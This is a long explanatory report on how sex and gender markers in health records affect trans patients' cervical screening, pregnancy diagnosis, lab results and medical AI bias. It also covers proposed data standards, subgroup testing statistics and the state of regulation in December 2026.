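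A missing invitation to cervical screening is usually worse than an unneeded one, because screening can find cell changes before they become cancer. An unneeded invitation wastes a letter and may upset the recipient. Most trans men of screening age probably still have a cervix. In *Attitudes of transgender men and non-binary people to cervical screening*, Berner, Connolly and colleagues (2021) describe a 2019 survey of UK trans men and non-binary people assigned female at birth. Nine of 131 had had a hysterectomy, though most respondents were under 30.

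### Opting in to cervical screening

The screening programme's previous IT system could not send invitations to people registered as male or accept their test results. A GP or nurse could still take a sample, but had to tell the laboratory to return the result to the practice. The practice then had to pass on the result, refer the patient if necessary and remember when the next test was due. One person in the 2019 survey said the NHS had refused to hand over results because they were under a male marker.

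Since 1 April 2025, people registered as male have been able to opt in to routine cervical screening invitations. Under the August 2026 guidance, *NHS cervical screening*, they can do so through their GP practice, a sexual health clinic or a transgender health clinic. According to the NHS Cervical Screening Programme's guide for practice staff, *Improving access to cervical screening for transgender and non-binary people*, a clinician then discusses screening with the patient, gets their consent, and signs a form for the office that runs the invitations. The patient should then get a letter every five years until the age of 64, as women do.

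This is an improvement, but it only helps people who know they need to ask. In the 2019 survey, 61% of respondents knew that the NHS did not routinely invite people registered as male. Awareness may have risen since, but the respondents were patients of a gender identity clinic or a sexual health service for trans people, so they were probably better informed than most.

An NHS overview of the programme, *Cervical screening*, was last updated in May 2026 and still states that the IT systems cannot include people registered as male. The sentence is probably left over from the old system, but a receptionist who relied on it could wrongly tell a patient that they cannot opt in.

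Opting in also affects access to self-testing, a vaginal swab taken at home to check for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. The NHS is introducing self-testing, by invitation only, for people aged 30 to 65 who have not attended after earlier invitations. A trans man who has never opted in therefore cannot get a kit. Under the current wording, one who has just opted in would presumably have to miss an ordinary appointment before being offered a kit.

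Self-testing may suit this group particularly well. Long-term testosterone can make the usual examination painful, and 53% of the people Berner and colleagues surveyed wanted the option of taking their own swab. Some were unsure whether they could do it properly or whether it would be as reliable as the usual examination.

### Finding the people the system has lost

Practices can also look for eligible patients and offer to opt them in. Some people registered as male are already in the new IT system, for example because they changed their gender marker after 24 June 2024 and kept their NHS number. Others are missing, including people with no screening history and people who moved from abroad already registered as male.

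Some patients have received a new NHS number when they changed their gender marker, and the NHS Cervical Screening Programme warns that their screening history cannot then be transferred. A trans man with a previous abnormal result could lose the record showing that he should be screened again sooner.

The guide suggests searching for codes for gender dysphoria (distress about the mismatch between a person's gender and body), hormone prescriptions, and referrals to transgender services. These searches find many patients but, like the research algorithms described earlier, miss people who never sought such treatment. One early-adopting practice searched for patients aged 24 to 64 and coded each one as having or not having a cervix, which is more useful for screening than either sex marker.

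Automatic invitations would reach more people, but not all trans men want them. In the 2019 survey, 51% were in favour and 25% were unsure. Some feared a letter would reveal to others that they were trans. But only 19% thought they would remember to attend without a reminder.

The marker is only one reason for low attendance. Among 52 people who had avoided screening because of their gender identity, 41 said they did not identify with that part of the body or like thinking about it. More than half worried about difficult questions or other people's reactions. An invitation does little to address these concerns, although it might let people know that the service expects them.

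Berner and colleagues cannot estimate from their survey how much screening people miss because of the gender marker in their records. About one in ten of those they emailed took part, and 73 of the 137 participants were too young for screening. Of the 64 who were eligible, 37 had been screened at least once and eight had never received an invitation. The survey is more useful for identifying obstacles to screening than for estimating how many people face them.

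### Sweden: the right policy and the wrong field

Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare requires healthcare regions to offer cervical screening to everyone assigned female at birth, which includes trans men. But the invitation system uses legal gender, which appears in the second-to-last digit of each resident's personal identity number. An even digit means female and an odd one male, so a trans man who changes his legal gender gets a new number and is no longer invited.

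Kleijberg and Eriksson (2025), in *Transgender Men's and Non‐Binary People's Experiences of Cervical Cancer Screening*, interviewed 18 people assigned female at birth, nine of whom had male legal gender. One trans man in his thirties had kept his female legal gender partly to stay on the list for screening invitations. He said he did not have the energy to keep calling the health centre and that waiting for an invitation was much easier.

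Another man asked for screening after changing his legal gender, but the clinic wanted a certificate from a health authority confirming that he was eligible. He tried to get one, failed, and gave up. In one city, a midwife told a man in his sixties that he would have to contact the clinic himself in a few years. In another city, staff told him they could put him on a list for invitations, but he never received one.

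Other participants had no trouble booking, and two men said that their clinics invited them regularly, though neither knew why. Sweden's official health website advised men in this position to seek a referral from the doctor who had assessed them for gender dysphoria, but none of the 18 participants had seen that advice.

Kleijberg and Eriksson's interviews show how a mismatch between the policy and the database affects individual people. The policy refers to sex assigned at birth, but the number used for invitations doesn't record that sex once a person's legal gender has changed. The interviews can't show what share of Swedish trans men miss screening, because participants were recruited mostly by word of mouth and through trans groups on social media.

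### When a record counts as correct

A study from a Sydney emergency department shows that a correct gender marker is hard to define. In *Emergency department presentations by trans and gender diverse people in Sydney, Australia*, Symes, Derrick and colleagues (2025) identified 340 trans and non-binary patients who attended over five years. Their registered gender matched their identity in 47.1% of cases.

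| Group | Patients | Registered gender matched identity |
|---|---|---|
| Trans women | 172 | 108 (63%) |
| Trans men | 106 | 52 (49%) |
| Non-binary people | 62 | 0 |

A mismatch between a patient's record and identity can lead staff to use the wrong name or pronoun. In 22.6% of the discharge letters, clinicians had written the patient's former name or gender in the part of the letter they controlled. The study measured whether records matched identity but did not measure whether mistakes harmed patients' treatment. The 52 trans men whose records counted as correct were registered as male, which in England would stop their automatic invitations to cervical screening.

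The 47.1% figure is also uncertain because the researchers found patients by searching for certain words in triage notes, a gender recorded as "Indeterminate" or "Unknown", and recorded names that included a preferred name. Staff may be more likely to make such notes when a record doesn't match the patient, which would make mismatches look more common than they are. The search would also have missed patients who didn't say they were trans, and many of their records may have been wrong.

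### Test results and alerts

Laboratories face a related problem when the normal range for a test differs by sex. The laboratory computer typically applies the range that matches the patient's marker. With the troponin test described earlier, changing the marker from female to male could turn the same result from abnormal to normal.

A 2025 review of official data by Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, warned of this danger. According to The Independent, the review reported that laboratories had wrongly assessed or rejected samples after patients changed their markers. It is clear how these errors can happen, but not how often they harm patients.

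Changing the marker back to sex at birth would not always give the right range either. Testosterone affects muscle and blood, so a trans man who has taken it for years may be closer to the male range on some tests. A clinician who knows about the treatment can take it into account, but has no reason to check the range if the software applies it without flagging it.

Alerts can fail in the same way. *Beyond the Binary* (Lunde, Spigel and colleagues, 2021) describes records that use birth sex to fill in recommendations for clinicians, such as a prostate examination. If a system instead uses a sex marker that has been changed, a doctor treating a trans man might see no reminder to consider pregnancy. The original report of the best-known missed pregnancy in a trans man gives a more complicated account, although the case seems at first to be an example of this problem.

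### A man with abdominal pain

*The Power and Limits of Classification* (Stroumsa, Roberts and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019) describes a 32-year-old man, given the name Sam, who came to an American emergency department after eight hours of severe abdominal pain. His blood pressure was 185/84. He had stopped taking testosterone and his blood pressure medicine after losing his insurance, and he had not had a period for several years.

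Sam's record listed him as male, but he told the triage nurse that he was a trans man. He had tested positive on a home pregnancy test that morning and said he had "peed himself", which in a pregnant patient can mean that the waters have broken. The nurse ordered a blood test for pregnancy but attributed his high blood pressure to missed medicine and rated the case as non-urgent.

Several hours later, a doctor saw the positive blood test and examined him. He was late in pregnancy, and the umbilical cord had slipped into the vagina, where pressure can cut off the baby's oxygen. Staff took him to the operating theatre for an emergency caesarean but could not find a fetal heartbeat. He delivered a stillborn baby.

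Despite the male marker, the nurse considered that Sam might be pregnant and ordered a test. Stroumsa and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to how she classified Sam. She had no clear category for a pregnant man, so the possibility of pregnancy did not change how urgent she thought the case was.

The record may still have contributed, because a male marker could have made it easier to see Sam as a man with untreated high blood pressure. A better system might have prompted the nurse to follow the pregnancy protocol. Stroumsa and colleagues recommend software that takes account of trans patients and flags a mismatch, but they do not report that any alert failed. The case is therefore much stronger evidence about staff judgement than about software.

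Stroumsa and colleagues argue that a cisgender woman with the same symptoms would almost surely have been seen sooner. That is very likely, but she would have differed from Sam in appearance as well as in her record, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. They say only that a faster response might have saved the baby. This is uncertain because nobody knew how long the cord had been out of place.

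Later accounts have simplified the story. Lunde and colleagues write that the record showed Sam's affirmed gender and that staff "therefore" treated him as a man with a non-urgent condition, which blames the record more than the original account does. *Reconceiving Reproductive Health Systems* reports that the delay led to an emergency caesarean, but the original describes a delivery without one.

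Sam's case suggests what could happen if an algorithm decided a patient's priority, although none did here. A triage model given only "male, 32, abdominal pain" would have less information than the nurse had. The large triage experiments described earlier could not test for this because the researchers had removed the pregnancy cases.

### A pregnancy found at 35 weeks

A more recent report, *Late Diagnosis of Pregnancy in a Transmasculine Patient on Testosterone* (Agrawal, Kanin and colleagues, 2025), describes an 18-year-old in Los Angeles who identified as a transgender male, used they/them pronouns and wanted to restart testosterone after a gap in treatment. The clinic knew from the start that the patient had been assigned female at birth. It normally takes a detailed history, including sexual health, at the first visit, but the patient was short of time, so they agreed to postpone it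 and restart testosterone straight away.

Eight weeks later, the level of oestradiol, a form of oestrogen, was 11,160 picograms per millilitre, almost 28 times the upper limit of the laboratory's mid-cycle range. It rose further over the following weeks. Possible explanations included pregnancy, laboratory error and a rare tumour. The doctors were concerned about a tumour and ordered an abdominal CT scan.

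Before the scan, another blood test suggested pregnancy, and an ultrasound showed a 35-week fetus. The patient gave birth to a healthy baby about two weeks later. They had reported having no period for two years, so a missed period could not have served as a warning.

The shortened first visit and the lack of an early pregnancy test can explain this delay, but a wrong sex marker cannot. The guidelines at the time did not say whether to test patients for pregnancy before starting testosterone, and Agrawal and colleagues recommend a low threshold for testing. Accurate information about a patient's body helps only if someone acts on it, and the gynaecology scheduling experiment described earlier suggests the same is true of software.

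### How common such cases are

These two reports cannot show how often hospitals miss pregnancies in trans men. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual or instructive, so a stillbirth after a long wait is far more likely to reach a journal than a pregnancy that staff recognised quickly. The reports also do not give the total number of pregnant trans men who sought care, which is needed to calculate a rate.

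The reports also lack a comparison group. Some cisgender women also learn very late that they are pregnant, so researchers would have to follow both groups and compare the delays to find out whether trans men face a higher risk. Even if a study found no missed diagnoses in 300 pregnancies among trans men, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

Other research cannot yet fill the gap. In *Transmasculine pregnancy*, Meads, Daniels and colleagues (2026) searched for all the quantitative evidence published from 2000 to August 2024 and wrote that little is known about the subject.

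Trans patients are hard to find in health records. Symes and colleagues cite a validation study in which diagnosis codes identified about 21% of trans and gender-diverse people. Cancer statistics have the same weakness. Berner and colleagues cite an American study in which cervical cancer seemed less common in trans people than in cisgender women, with a ratio of 0.3. But the study could not separate trans men from trans women, who have no cervix, so the low ratio is weak evidence about trans men's risk.

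### Three errors in medical machine learning

Researchers who train models on health records inherit these problems, often without noticing. In *Sex Trouble*, Albert and Delano (2022) looked at machine learning papers that used health records and found none that explained how the sex data had been gathered or what the sex field meant. They describe three common errors.

Some researchers use the term "sex confusion" for failing to establish what the sex field in a dataset represents. Their examples include a model by Marcus and colleagues that predicts who might benefit from medicine to prevent HIV. Male sex was one of its six strongest predictors, and it could not identify any cases among patients recorded as female. A trans woman might be recorded as either sex, depending on local rules and whether she had changed her record. Two trans women with the same risk could therefore get different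 predictions if their recorded sex differed.

"Sex obsession" is the belief that sex, usually as assigned at birth, is the variable that matters most. Albert and Delano give the example of a study of people who had developed heart disease early. The researchers wanted to measure gender separately from sex, so they combined several characteristics into a score. But they based the score on how well those characteristics predicted recorded sex, which assumed that everyone's gender matched their recorded sex. The same belief can also mislead researchers about cisgender patients. Women before and after menopause have the same recorded sex but very different oestrogen levels, so a model that depends on oestrogen should use measured levels.

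"Sex/gender slippage" means treating the two words as interchangeable. For example, a 2017 paper on a model of suicide risk listed "gender" among the model's important predictors. The hospital system that supplied the data did not start collecting gender identity until that year, so the model had almost certainly used the sex field. Trans people have a much higher risk of suicide, and a model trained on that field could not learn this directly. A reader might still take the paper as evidence about gender.

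Albert and Delano chose these examples to illustrate an argument and did not measure how many predictions were wrong. Existing data may not be enough to measure this for trans patients. Marcus and colleagues had too few HIV diagnoses among trans patients to calculate the model's sensitivity for them.

Criticism of the sex field can also go too far. *Sex in the medical machine*, a 2025 paper on Alzheimer's research, argues that building separate "pink" and "blue" models encourages people to treat sex as a self-evident cause and overlook social ones. The warning about how people interpret models is reasonable, but it does not show that leaving out sex would improve predictions. Albert and Delano themselves advise researchers not to assume either that sex and gender matter or that they don't.

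### Recording sex for everyone

The most prominent British proposal comes from the Sullivan review, which the previous Conservative government commissioned in 2024. Its main report, the Social Research Institute's *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, appeared in March 2025. Sullivan told the BBC that government-commissioned research should collect data on sex by default. The review also recommended that the NHS stop giving patients new NHS numbers and changed gender markers. According to Personnel Today, its reasons were that losing data on sex puts people at risk in clinical care and screening and prevents researchers from following people through a gender transition and beyond.

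The Independent's *Public bodies must not conflate sex with gender in data* reports that the review urged public bodies to ask about sex and gender identity in separate questions. The dispute is mainly over whether sex should be a binary entry that the patient cannot change.

If health records permanently stored sex at birth and screening software used it, a trans man with a cervix would be invited to cervical screening without having to opt in. Trans women would not get unneeded cervical invitations and would get useful ones for aneurysm screening. The change would not help a woman who has had a total hysterectomy, which removes the cervix along with the womb. Her record would correctly say female, and the system would keep inviting her until someone reported that she had no cervix.

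Critics argue that the change would harm trans patients. In the first peer-reviewed response to the review, Jay Todd and Felicity Callard argue that the review promotes the exclusion of trans people from research and data collection, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations*. Writing about Sam six years earlier, Stroumsa and colleagues rejected the idea of stopping trans people from changing their records, noting that a legal marker can affect safety, insurance and employment.

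Some patients might also avoid care if every receptionist could see their sex at birth. The NHS guide cites a 2018 survey in which 37% of trans people said they avoided health services for fear of discrimination. The survey does not show that a fixed sex marker would increase avoidance, but any increase could offset some of the benefit of better screening invitations.

Part of the harm the review describes could be prevented without fixing the marker. Patients lose their screening history because they are given a new NHS number, so keeping the old number or securely linking it to the new one would preserve that history.

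The government has acted on one part of the recommendation. NHS England (2025) told clinicians that the Health Secretary had stopped changes to NHS numbers and gender markers for under-18s with immediate effect. This has little direct effect on cervical screening, because invitations begin at age 24 and a half and adults can still change their marker before then. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review*, ministers said they were still assessing the wider recommendations and developing standards for both sex and gender identity.

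The rules may have changed again since then. The Christian Institute's *NHS embeds biological sex in core data*, a campaign group's report from August 2026, states that recording biological sex on NHS patient records is now mandatory. Screening guidance from that month still based invitations on how the GP had registered the patient, so the new requirement will not affect who is invited until the invitation software uses recorded biological sex.

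### Separate fields

Stroumsa and colleagues propose recording sex at birth, gender identity and legal sex separately. Symes and colleagues recommend a simpler version, in which staff ask about sex assigned at birth and current gender when they register a patient. The software could then use sex at birth to choose whom to invite for screening and gender to address the letter, so a trans man could be invited without being called "Ms".

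In practice, this overlaps a good deal with what Sullivan recommends. The main difference is that patients could still change the marker staff see most often, while their recorded birth sex stayed available for clinical use. This would need strict rules about who can see which field. It also depends on being able to ask patients about gender identity, which US federal forms no longer do. It helps the woman who has had a hysterectomy no more than Sullivan's proposal does, because none of the fields records whether she has a cervix.

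### An organ inventory

An organ inventory records which organs a patient has. Albert and Delano recommend one for machine learning, and Berner and colleagues suggest a "body organ checklist" for screening, which would also let patients opt out of reminders that distress them. The table compares how each approach would handle the two patients.

| Basis for invitations | Trans man with a cervix, registered as male | Woman after total hysterectomy |
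|---|---|---|
| Current marker | Gets no invitation unless he opts in | Gets invitations until someone reports the operation |
| Sex at birth, recorded for everyone | Gets an invitation | Gets invitations until someone reports the operation |
| Separate fields, with sex at birth used for screening | Gets an invitation that can reflect his gender | Gets invitations until someone reports the operation |
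| Organ inventory | Gets an invitation if the entry is complete | Gets no invitation if the entry is up to date |

The inventory is the only approach that can handle both patients without a separate correction, but someone has to fill it in. It also has to list the cervix separately from the womb, because some hysterectomies leave the cervix in place.

Blank entries are the greatest danger of an organ inventory. Suppose an area has 100,000 people due for cervical screening, including 200 trans men registered as male. A system based on the registered marker misses those 200 unless they opt in. If the inventory is blank for 2% of the 100,000, and the software treats a blank as no cervix, it misses 2,000 people, nearly all of them women. It would be safer to use sex at birth whenever the inventory is blank, so the inventory works best alongside a record of sex rather than replacing it.

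An organ inventory has the same privacy problem as a field for birth sex, because a cervix listed next to a male marker reveals just as clearly that someone is trans. Patients would also have to trust staff enough to answer questions about their organs, which some would find more intrusive than a question about sex.

The inventory could prompt staff to ask about pregnancy. A record showing that Sam had a womb might have led the nurse to the pregnancy protocol, though she already had enough information to follow it. In the Los Angeles case, the clinic already had the information it needed, so only a rule about testing would have helped. Such rules can also cause harm. *Reconceiving Reproductive Health Systems* describes a trans man whose hospital required a pregnancy test before weight-loss surgery, which he found humiliating. A prompt to discuss pregnancy and offer a test would leave more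 room for judgement than an automatic requirement.

Some decisions do not depend on which organs a patient has. Everyone has an aorta, so an organ inventory cannot determine who should have aneurysm screening, and the programme would still need a record of each patient's sex at birth. Interpreting blood tests may also require a record of hormone treatment. For a trans man on testosterone, a list of organs would show that he has a cervix but not which reference range the laboratory should use for his troponin.

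## Remedies in data collection, testing and regulation

An organ inventory makes one patient's record more accurate. Many of the other faults described so far begin earlier, when researchers decide whom to recruit or developers decide which data to use and how to test a model. Funders, researchers and regulators have proposed remedies for each of these stages. Several are now official policy, but there is hardly any evidence yet that they improve patients' care.

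### Funders' rules on sex and gender

The main attempt in the UK to change who takes part in health research is the Medical Science Sex and Gender Equity (MESSAGE) project, led by The George Institute for Global Health, a medical research organisation. According to the institute's *Top UK biomedical research funders support first-of-its-kind sex and gender policy*, 29 organisations, which together put an estimated £4.1 billion a year into UK medical research, signed a statement of support.

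The project's model policy for funders, The George Institute's *Accounting for sex and gender in biomedical, health and care research* (2024), covers laboratory, clinical and population studies. Grant applicants describe which aspects of sex or gender they will account for, what mix of participants they want, how they will recruit them, and how they will analyse the results by sex or gender. They need evidence to justify leaving any of this out. Pointing out that earlier studies included only men, or that women's hormones vary, is not normally enough. Single-sex studies are acceptable for conditions that only one sex can have, such as ovarian cancer.

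Funders have started to apply these ideas. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a large government funder, made a version of them a condition of its domestic grants on 10 November 2025, as *Accounting for Sex and Gender in Research* (Hadfield-Hudson, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its researchers must also say so if they know participants' sex only as assigned at birth. Wellcome and the British Heart Foundation have also launched policies, according to The George Institute's *Major UK funders launch first-of-their-kind sex and gender policies*. Australia introduced a similar requirement for grant rounds opening from January 2026, according to its national medical research council (NHMRC, 2025).

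These policies will change new studies more than they change AI, because many models are trained on records that already exist. Under the MESSAGE policy, researchers who use existing data describe the mix of people in it and compare that mix with the population of interest, but they don't have to correct an imbalance. Reviewers would still learn that a dataset contained few women before funding a model trained on it. The NIHR policy does not apply to infrastructure funding, global health research or projects funded before the launch, and no funder's policy binds a company that spends its own money.

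It is too early to say whether the policies work. The MESSAGE team is still working with funders on ways to measure their effect. NIHR checks progress reports against each project's plan, which can show whether researchers did what they promised but not whether patients benefited. Women's share of participants in heart trials seems to have grown since the American rules of 1993, which is somewhat encouraging, although much else changed over the same period.

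### Recording life stage and hormone use

A dataset can have equal numbers of women and men and still lack information on menopause, pregnancy or hormone treatment. All three can affect a cycle app's predictions and how a blood test result should be interpreted.

The MESSAGE policy lists hormone profile among the characteristics that a study might account for. According to a footnote, however, researchers are not expected to account for hormone treatment (including contraception), the stage of the menstrual cycle, or the hormonal changes of puberty, pregnancy and menopause, although studying these may be worthwhile. The exemption presumably keeps studies affordable, since every extra group needs more participants.

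Recording a participant's hormone use costs much less than recruiting enough people to analyse its effects. A few questions would cover most of what a developer needs: whether periods are regular, irregular or absent and why, whether the person is pregnant or has recently given birth, which hormones they take, and whether they still have ovaries. The answers also need a date, because they change. Age is a poor substitute for these questions, since one woman of 50 may have regular cycles while another has taken hormones since having her ovaries removed at 40.

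Later researchers can combine the small groups only if each study records these facts, because no later analysis can recover missing ones. This is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested whether adding such fields to a dataset improves decisions about patients.

### Sharing data without exposing people

Schor and colleagues have put their list of 84 data sources online, where other researchers can add to it, and they call for an international database of datasets suitable for women's health AI. They accept that privacy law will keep some data closed. The owners of a closed dataset can still publish a description of what it contains and how to apply for access. Flo does not currently publish all of this information about its data.

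A good list of datasets would save developers time and might make them less likely to use whichever file is easiest to download. It would not fix the shortage of shared endometriosis scans. The list was published in 2026, and no evidence so far shows that it has led to better models.

Collecting more reproductive data can harm the people it describes. Anokwuru, Nwuzoh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating algorithmic tools in reproductive health* that where abortion is restricted, data from a cycle app could expose its user to surveillance or legal consequences. For example, a log in which periods stop for ten weeks and then resume might suggest a pregnancy that ended. Removing names gives limited protection because location and behaviour can still identify a person. The article argues for better governance but does not count how often authorities have used such data, so it supports caution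 without showing how large the risk is.

One way to reduce the risk is to keep health records where they are. OpenSAFELY already does roughly this. Researchers send in code, which runs on the records, and get back checked summary results. Bashir and colleagues suggest federated learning for pregnancy models, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Those changes can still leak some information, but far less than a copy of the records would.

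Neither method helps with data that a company should not have collected. An app that stores cycle dates only on the user's phone would protect her better, but researchers would lose the large datasets that showed how much real cycles vary.

### What STANDING Together asks for

Developers also need to know how a dataset was created. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who make health datasets and 11 for people who use them.

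The makers of a dataset write a plain summary of it and describe its known faults. The table lists some of what they should record, with examples from earlier sections that show why it matters.

| What the makers record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from and how people were selected | Every woman in the comparison group for the Endotest had symptoms that had led to surgery |
| Which groups are present and which are missing | Most of the women in UK Biobank are white British |
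| How each characteristic was recorded or changed | A sex marker may reflect a birth certificate, a legal change or a clerk's assumption |
| Changes over time | The US transplant network replaced "Gender" with "Birth sex" |
| Who assigned the labels, and how | A depression label may come from a doctor's diagnosis or from a questionnaire that everyone fills in |
| Any artificial records | Most of the artificial women added to the liver data were healthy |

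The users name in advance the groups that a model might serve badly, report its results for each, and look for unexpected gaps. They state whether the model uses characteristics such as sex and explain any method they used to even out its performance between groups. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such methods because research on them is unsettled, which fits the mixed results of rebalancing described earlier.

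Some recommendations conflict. A dataset should include characteristics linked to health, but if these could identify or endanger someone, its makers should publish group totals instead. Totals protect people but prevent developers from testing how well a model works for each subgroup. A developer who knows that 40 of 30,000 patients are trans, but not which 40, cannot work out how many of them the model missed. A service that runs the model on the full records could, but such services often withhold very small counts, so the smallest groups may still be missing from the results.

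The recommendations came from a Delphi study, in which participants vote and comment in several rounds and the organisers revise the text in between. The first round had 194 participants, and 26 people settled the final version at a two-day meeting. Online participants rejected no items, but removing one required 75% of them to vote against it. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have accepted items without much thought.

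The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them. The team tested drafts on datasets about COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. These tests could show whether the recommendations were usable, but not whether they helped patients. A developer could also document a serious fault accurately and still sell the product.

Alderman and colleagues want funders to pay for the work, which they concede small teams may struggle to do. Cato (2026), in *Bridging the Gender Gap in Health Care Innovation*, counts roughly 4,300 companies in women's health and cites a World Economic Forum estimate that women's health gets 6% of private healthcare investment. Costly rules could therefore discourage the products that women lack. The burden should fall over time, because a dataset's makers can document it once for all later users.

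### A subgroup test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that reads triage notes and flags possible heart attacks. Staff first choose the groups to compare, using published research and the advice of clinicians and patients. They might choose women and men, women before and after menopause, pregnant patients, and trans patients taking hormones.

Staff testing a model need to choose which groups to compare before they see any results. If the model works equally well for everyone and they make 20 independent comparisons, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. If they chose the groups afterwards, they could find a bias that does not exist or leave out one that does.

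Next, the evaluators decide what counts as a heart attack. The evaluation should use a group in which every patient had troponin measured, so that the labels do not depend on whom doctors chose to test. It should also apply separate troponin limits for women and men. Otherwise, the model would be scored as correct when it missed some women with heart damage.

The staff then choose the error that matters most, here the false-negative rate, and decide how large a gap between groups they would accept. They run the model with the same settings the clinic will use and report each group's result with its margin of error. They report patients whose sex is blank or recorded as "unknown" separately, because leaving them out could hide a problem. If an unexpected gap appears in some other group, the staff check it on new patients before acting.

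To address a performance gap between groups, the developer might collect better data or correct the labels, and the hospital might limit the model to patients for whom it works. Removing sex as an input is another option, but it can make the model less accurate, as hiding demographic details did for some of the triage models. Testing the model with and without that input shows whether including it reduces missed cases in each group.

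Developers can sometimes replace sex with the characteristic it stands in for. In the liver transplant score, for example, a kidney test less affected by muscle mass than creatinine could reduce the need for extra points for women. Such a test might also suit a trans man on testosterone better than either sex category.

Testing continues after release because patients, equipment and medical practice change. Monitoring is difficult because hospitals mostly investigate the people whom a model flags. In an invented example, a model screens 10,000 women for a disease and flags 500, of whom 100 have it. To estimate how many cases the model missed among the other 9,500, the hospital tests 500 of them at random and finds two cases. This suggests about 38 missed cases in all and a sensitivity of 72%. Because the estimate relies on only two cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about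 42% to 96%.

Bashir and colleagues recommend mandatory fairness audits before a model is used in pregnancy medicine. Finding a gap does not by itself improve care, however, and without prospective trials nobody knows whether these audits would help patients.

### How many patients a test needs

The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of people tested who have the condition, not the total number tested. For a sensitivity *p* measured in *n* people with the condition, the usual margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many cases. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the margin is about 21 percentage points either way with 20 women who have the condition, and about 5 with 400.

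The next table shows how many records a hospital would have to search to find those cases. It assumes that women are half the population, trans patients are 0.5%, and 2% of each group have the condition. These shares are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Cases in the group | Margin either way | Records needed for women | Records needed for trans patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points | 2,000 | 200,000 |
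| 100 | 10 points | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 400 | 5 points | 40,000 | 4 million |

One person in 200 is trans, and one trans patient in 50 has the condition, so one record in 10,000 is useful. Separate results for trans men and trans women, whose bodies and treatments differ, would require about twice as many records.

Comparing two groups also takes more cases than measuring one. If the model detects about 60% of cases in both women and men, testing it on 400 cases from each group gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the difference in detection rates. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 740 cases from each group.

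The 4 million figure assumes that the records show who is trans. If the hospital had to rely on diagnosis codes, which found about 21% of trans and gender-diverse people in the validation study mentioned earlier, it would have to search about 19 million records. A single hospital wouldn't have enough records, but a national collection such as OpenSAFELY might be large enough for a fairly common condition if it contains everything the model needs.

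Hospitals can pool their results. If 40 hospitals each have ten suitable cases, they can run the same version of the model and report only how many cases it found and missed. But the pooled result can hide differences between hospitals. A model that finds 90% of cases in half the hospitals and 30% in the rest has a pooled sensitivity of 60%, which is not accurate for any of them. The hospitals also need to define their sex and gender fields the same way.

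Targeted recruitment needs far fewer people. With the same invented shares, a study that recruited only trans patients would need 20,000 to find 400 cases. A study could instead recruit 400 trans people who already have the diagnosis. That would be enough to measure sensitivity, but not false alarms. These cases may be easier to detect, though, because doctors have already recognised the illness. Recruiting through gender clinics would also over-represent people who take hormones.

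NIHR and the MESSAGE policy do not require studies to include enough people for a statistically reliable result in every subgroup. This is a sensible compromise, because researchers can combine small results later if everyone publishes them. However, readers may mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that there is no gap. If a model found 60% of cases among 20 women and 80% among 20 men, the difference would not be statistically significant, but a real gap of 20 points would be serious.

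Larger samples make a test more precise, but so few people have run these more precise tests that no one knows whether they have improved care for trans patients.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Little of this testing is compulsory. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it means for bias |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: data rules for high-risk systems | Not yet in force | Developers will have to look for harmful bias in their data and correct it |
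| EU AI Act: use of sensitive data to find bias | In force | Developers may do this under strict conditions but do not have to |
| US Section 1557 rule on decision-support tools | In force | Healthcare providers must try to identify and reduce discrimination |
| US medical device law | In force | No general duty to publish results by sex |
| Medical device rules in Great Britain | In force | Manufacturers must monitor devices after sale, but have no general duty to publish results by sex |

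In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's data rules for high-risk systems, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Only devices that need an outside assessment count as high-risk.

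Many products will have even longer to comply. A company that lawfully put a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same design until it makes a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission can also lift some AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

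The permission to use sensitive data addresses a valid complaint that developers cannot find bias against a group if they are not allowed to know who belongs to it. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, but now also covers other developers and organisations that use AI. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, and the final law includes it.

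Developers must first consider whether artificial or less sensitive data would be enough. If not, they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it on time. Artificial records cannot show how often a model misses real patients, so there should be a good case for using real records in a properly designed subgroup test.

The EU has also made compliance easier for smaller companies, with simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. Some of these measures now apply to firms with up to 749 staff that are also below certain financial limits. This reasonably answers the cost objection, but a firm of that size can run an app with millions of users, so staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people a faulty product could harm.

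In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination, including on grounds of sex, in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Hospitals and other providers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of these tools, though they may know little about how the developer trained the model. The rule does not prescribe a particular test.

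A federal court later struck down parts of the rule that concerned gender identity and declared that HHS, the US health department, had exceeded its authority by treating discrimination over gender identity as sex discrimination. In June 2026 the department announced that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). The void provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026) do not include the section on decision-support tools. A hospital therefore still has to consider whether a triage tool underrates women, but its duty to trans patients under this rule is now much weaker.

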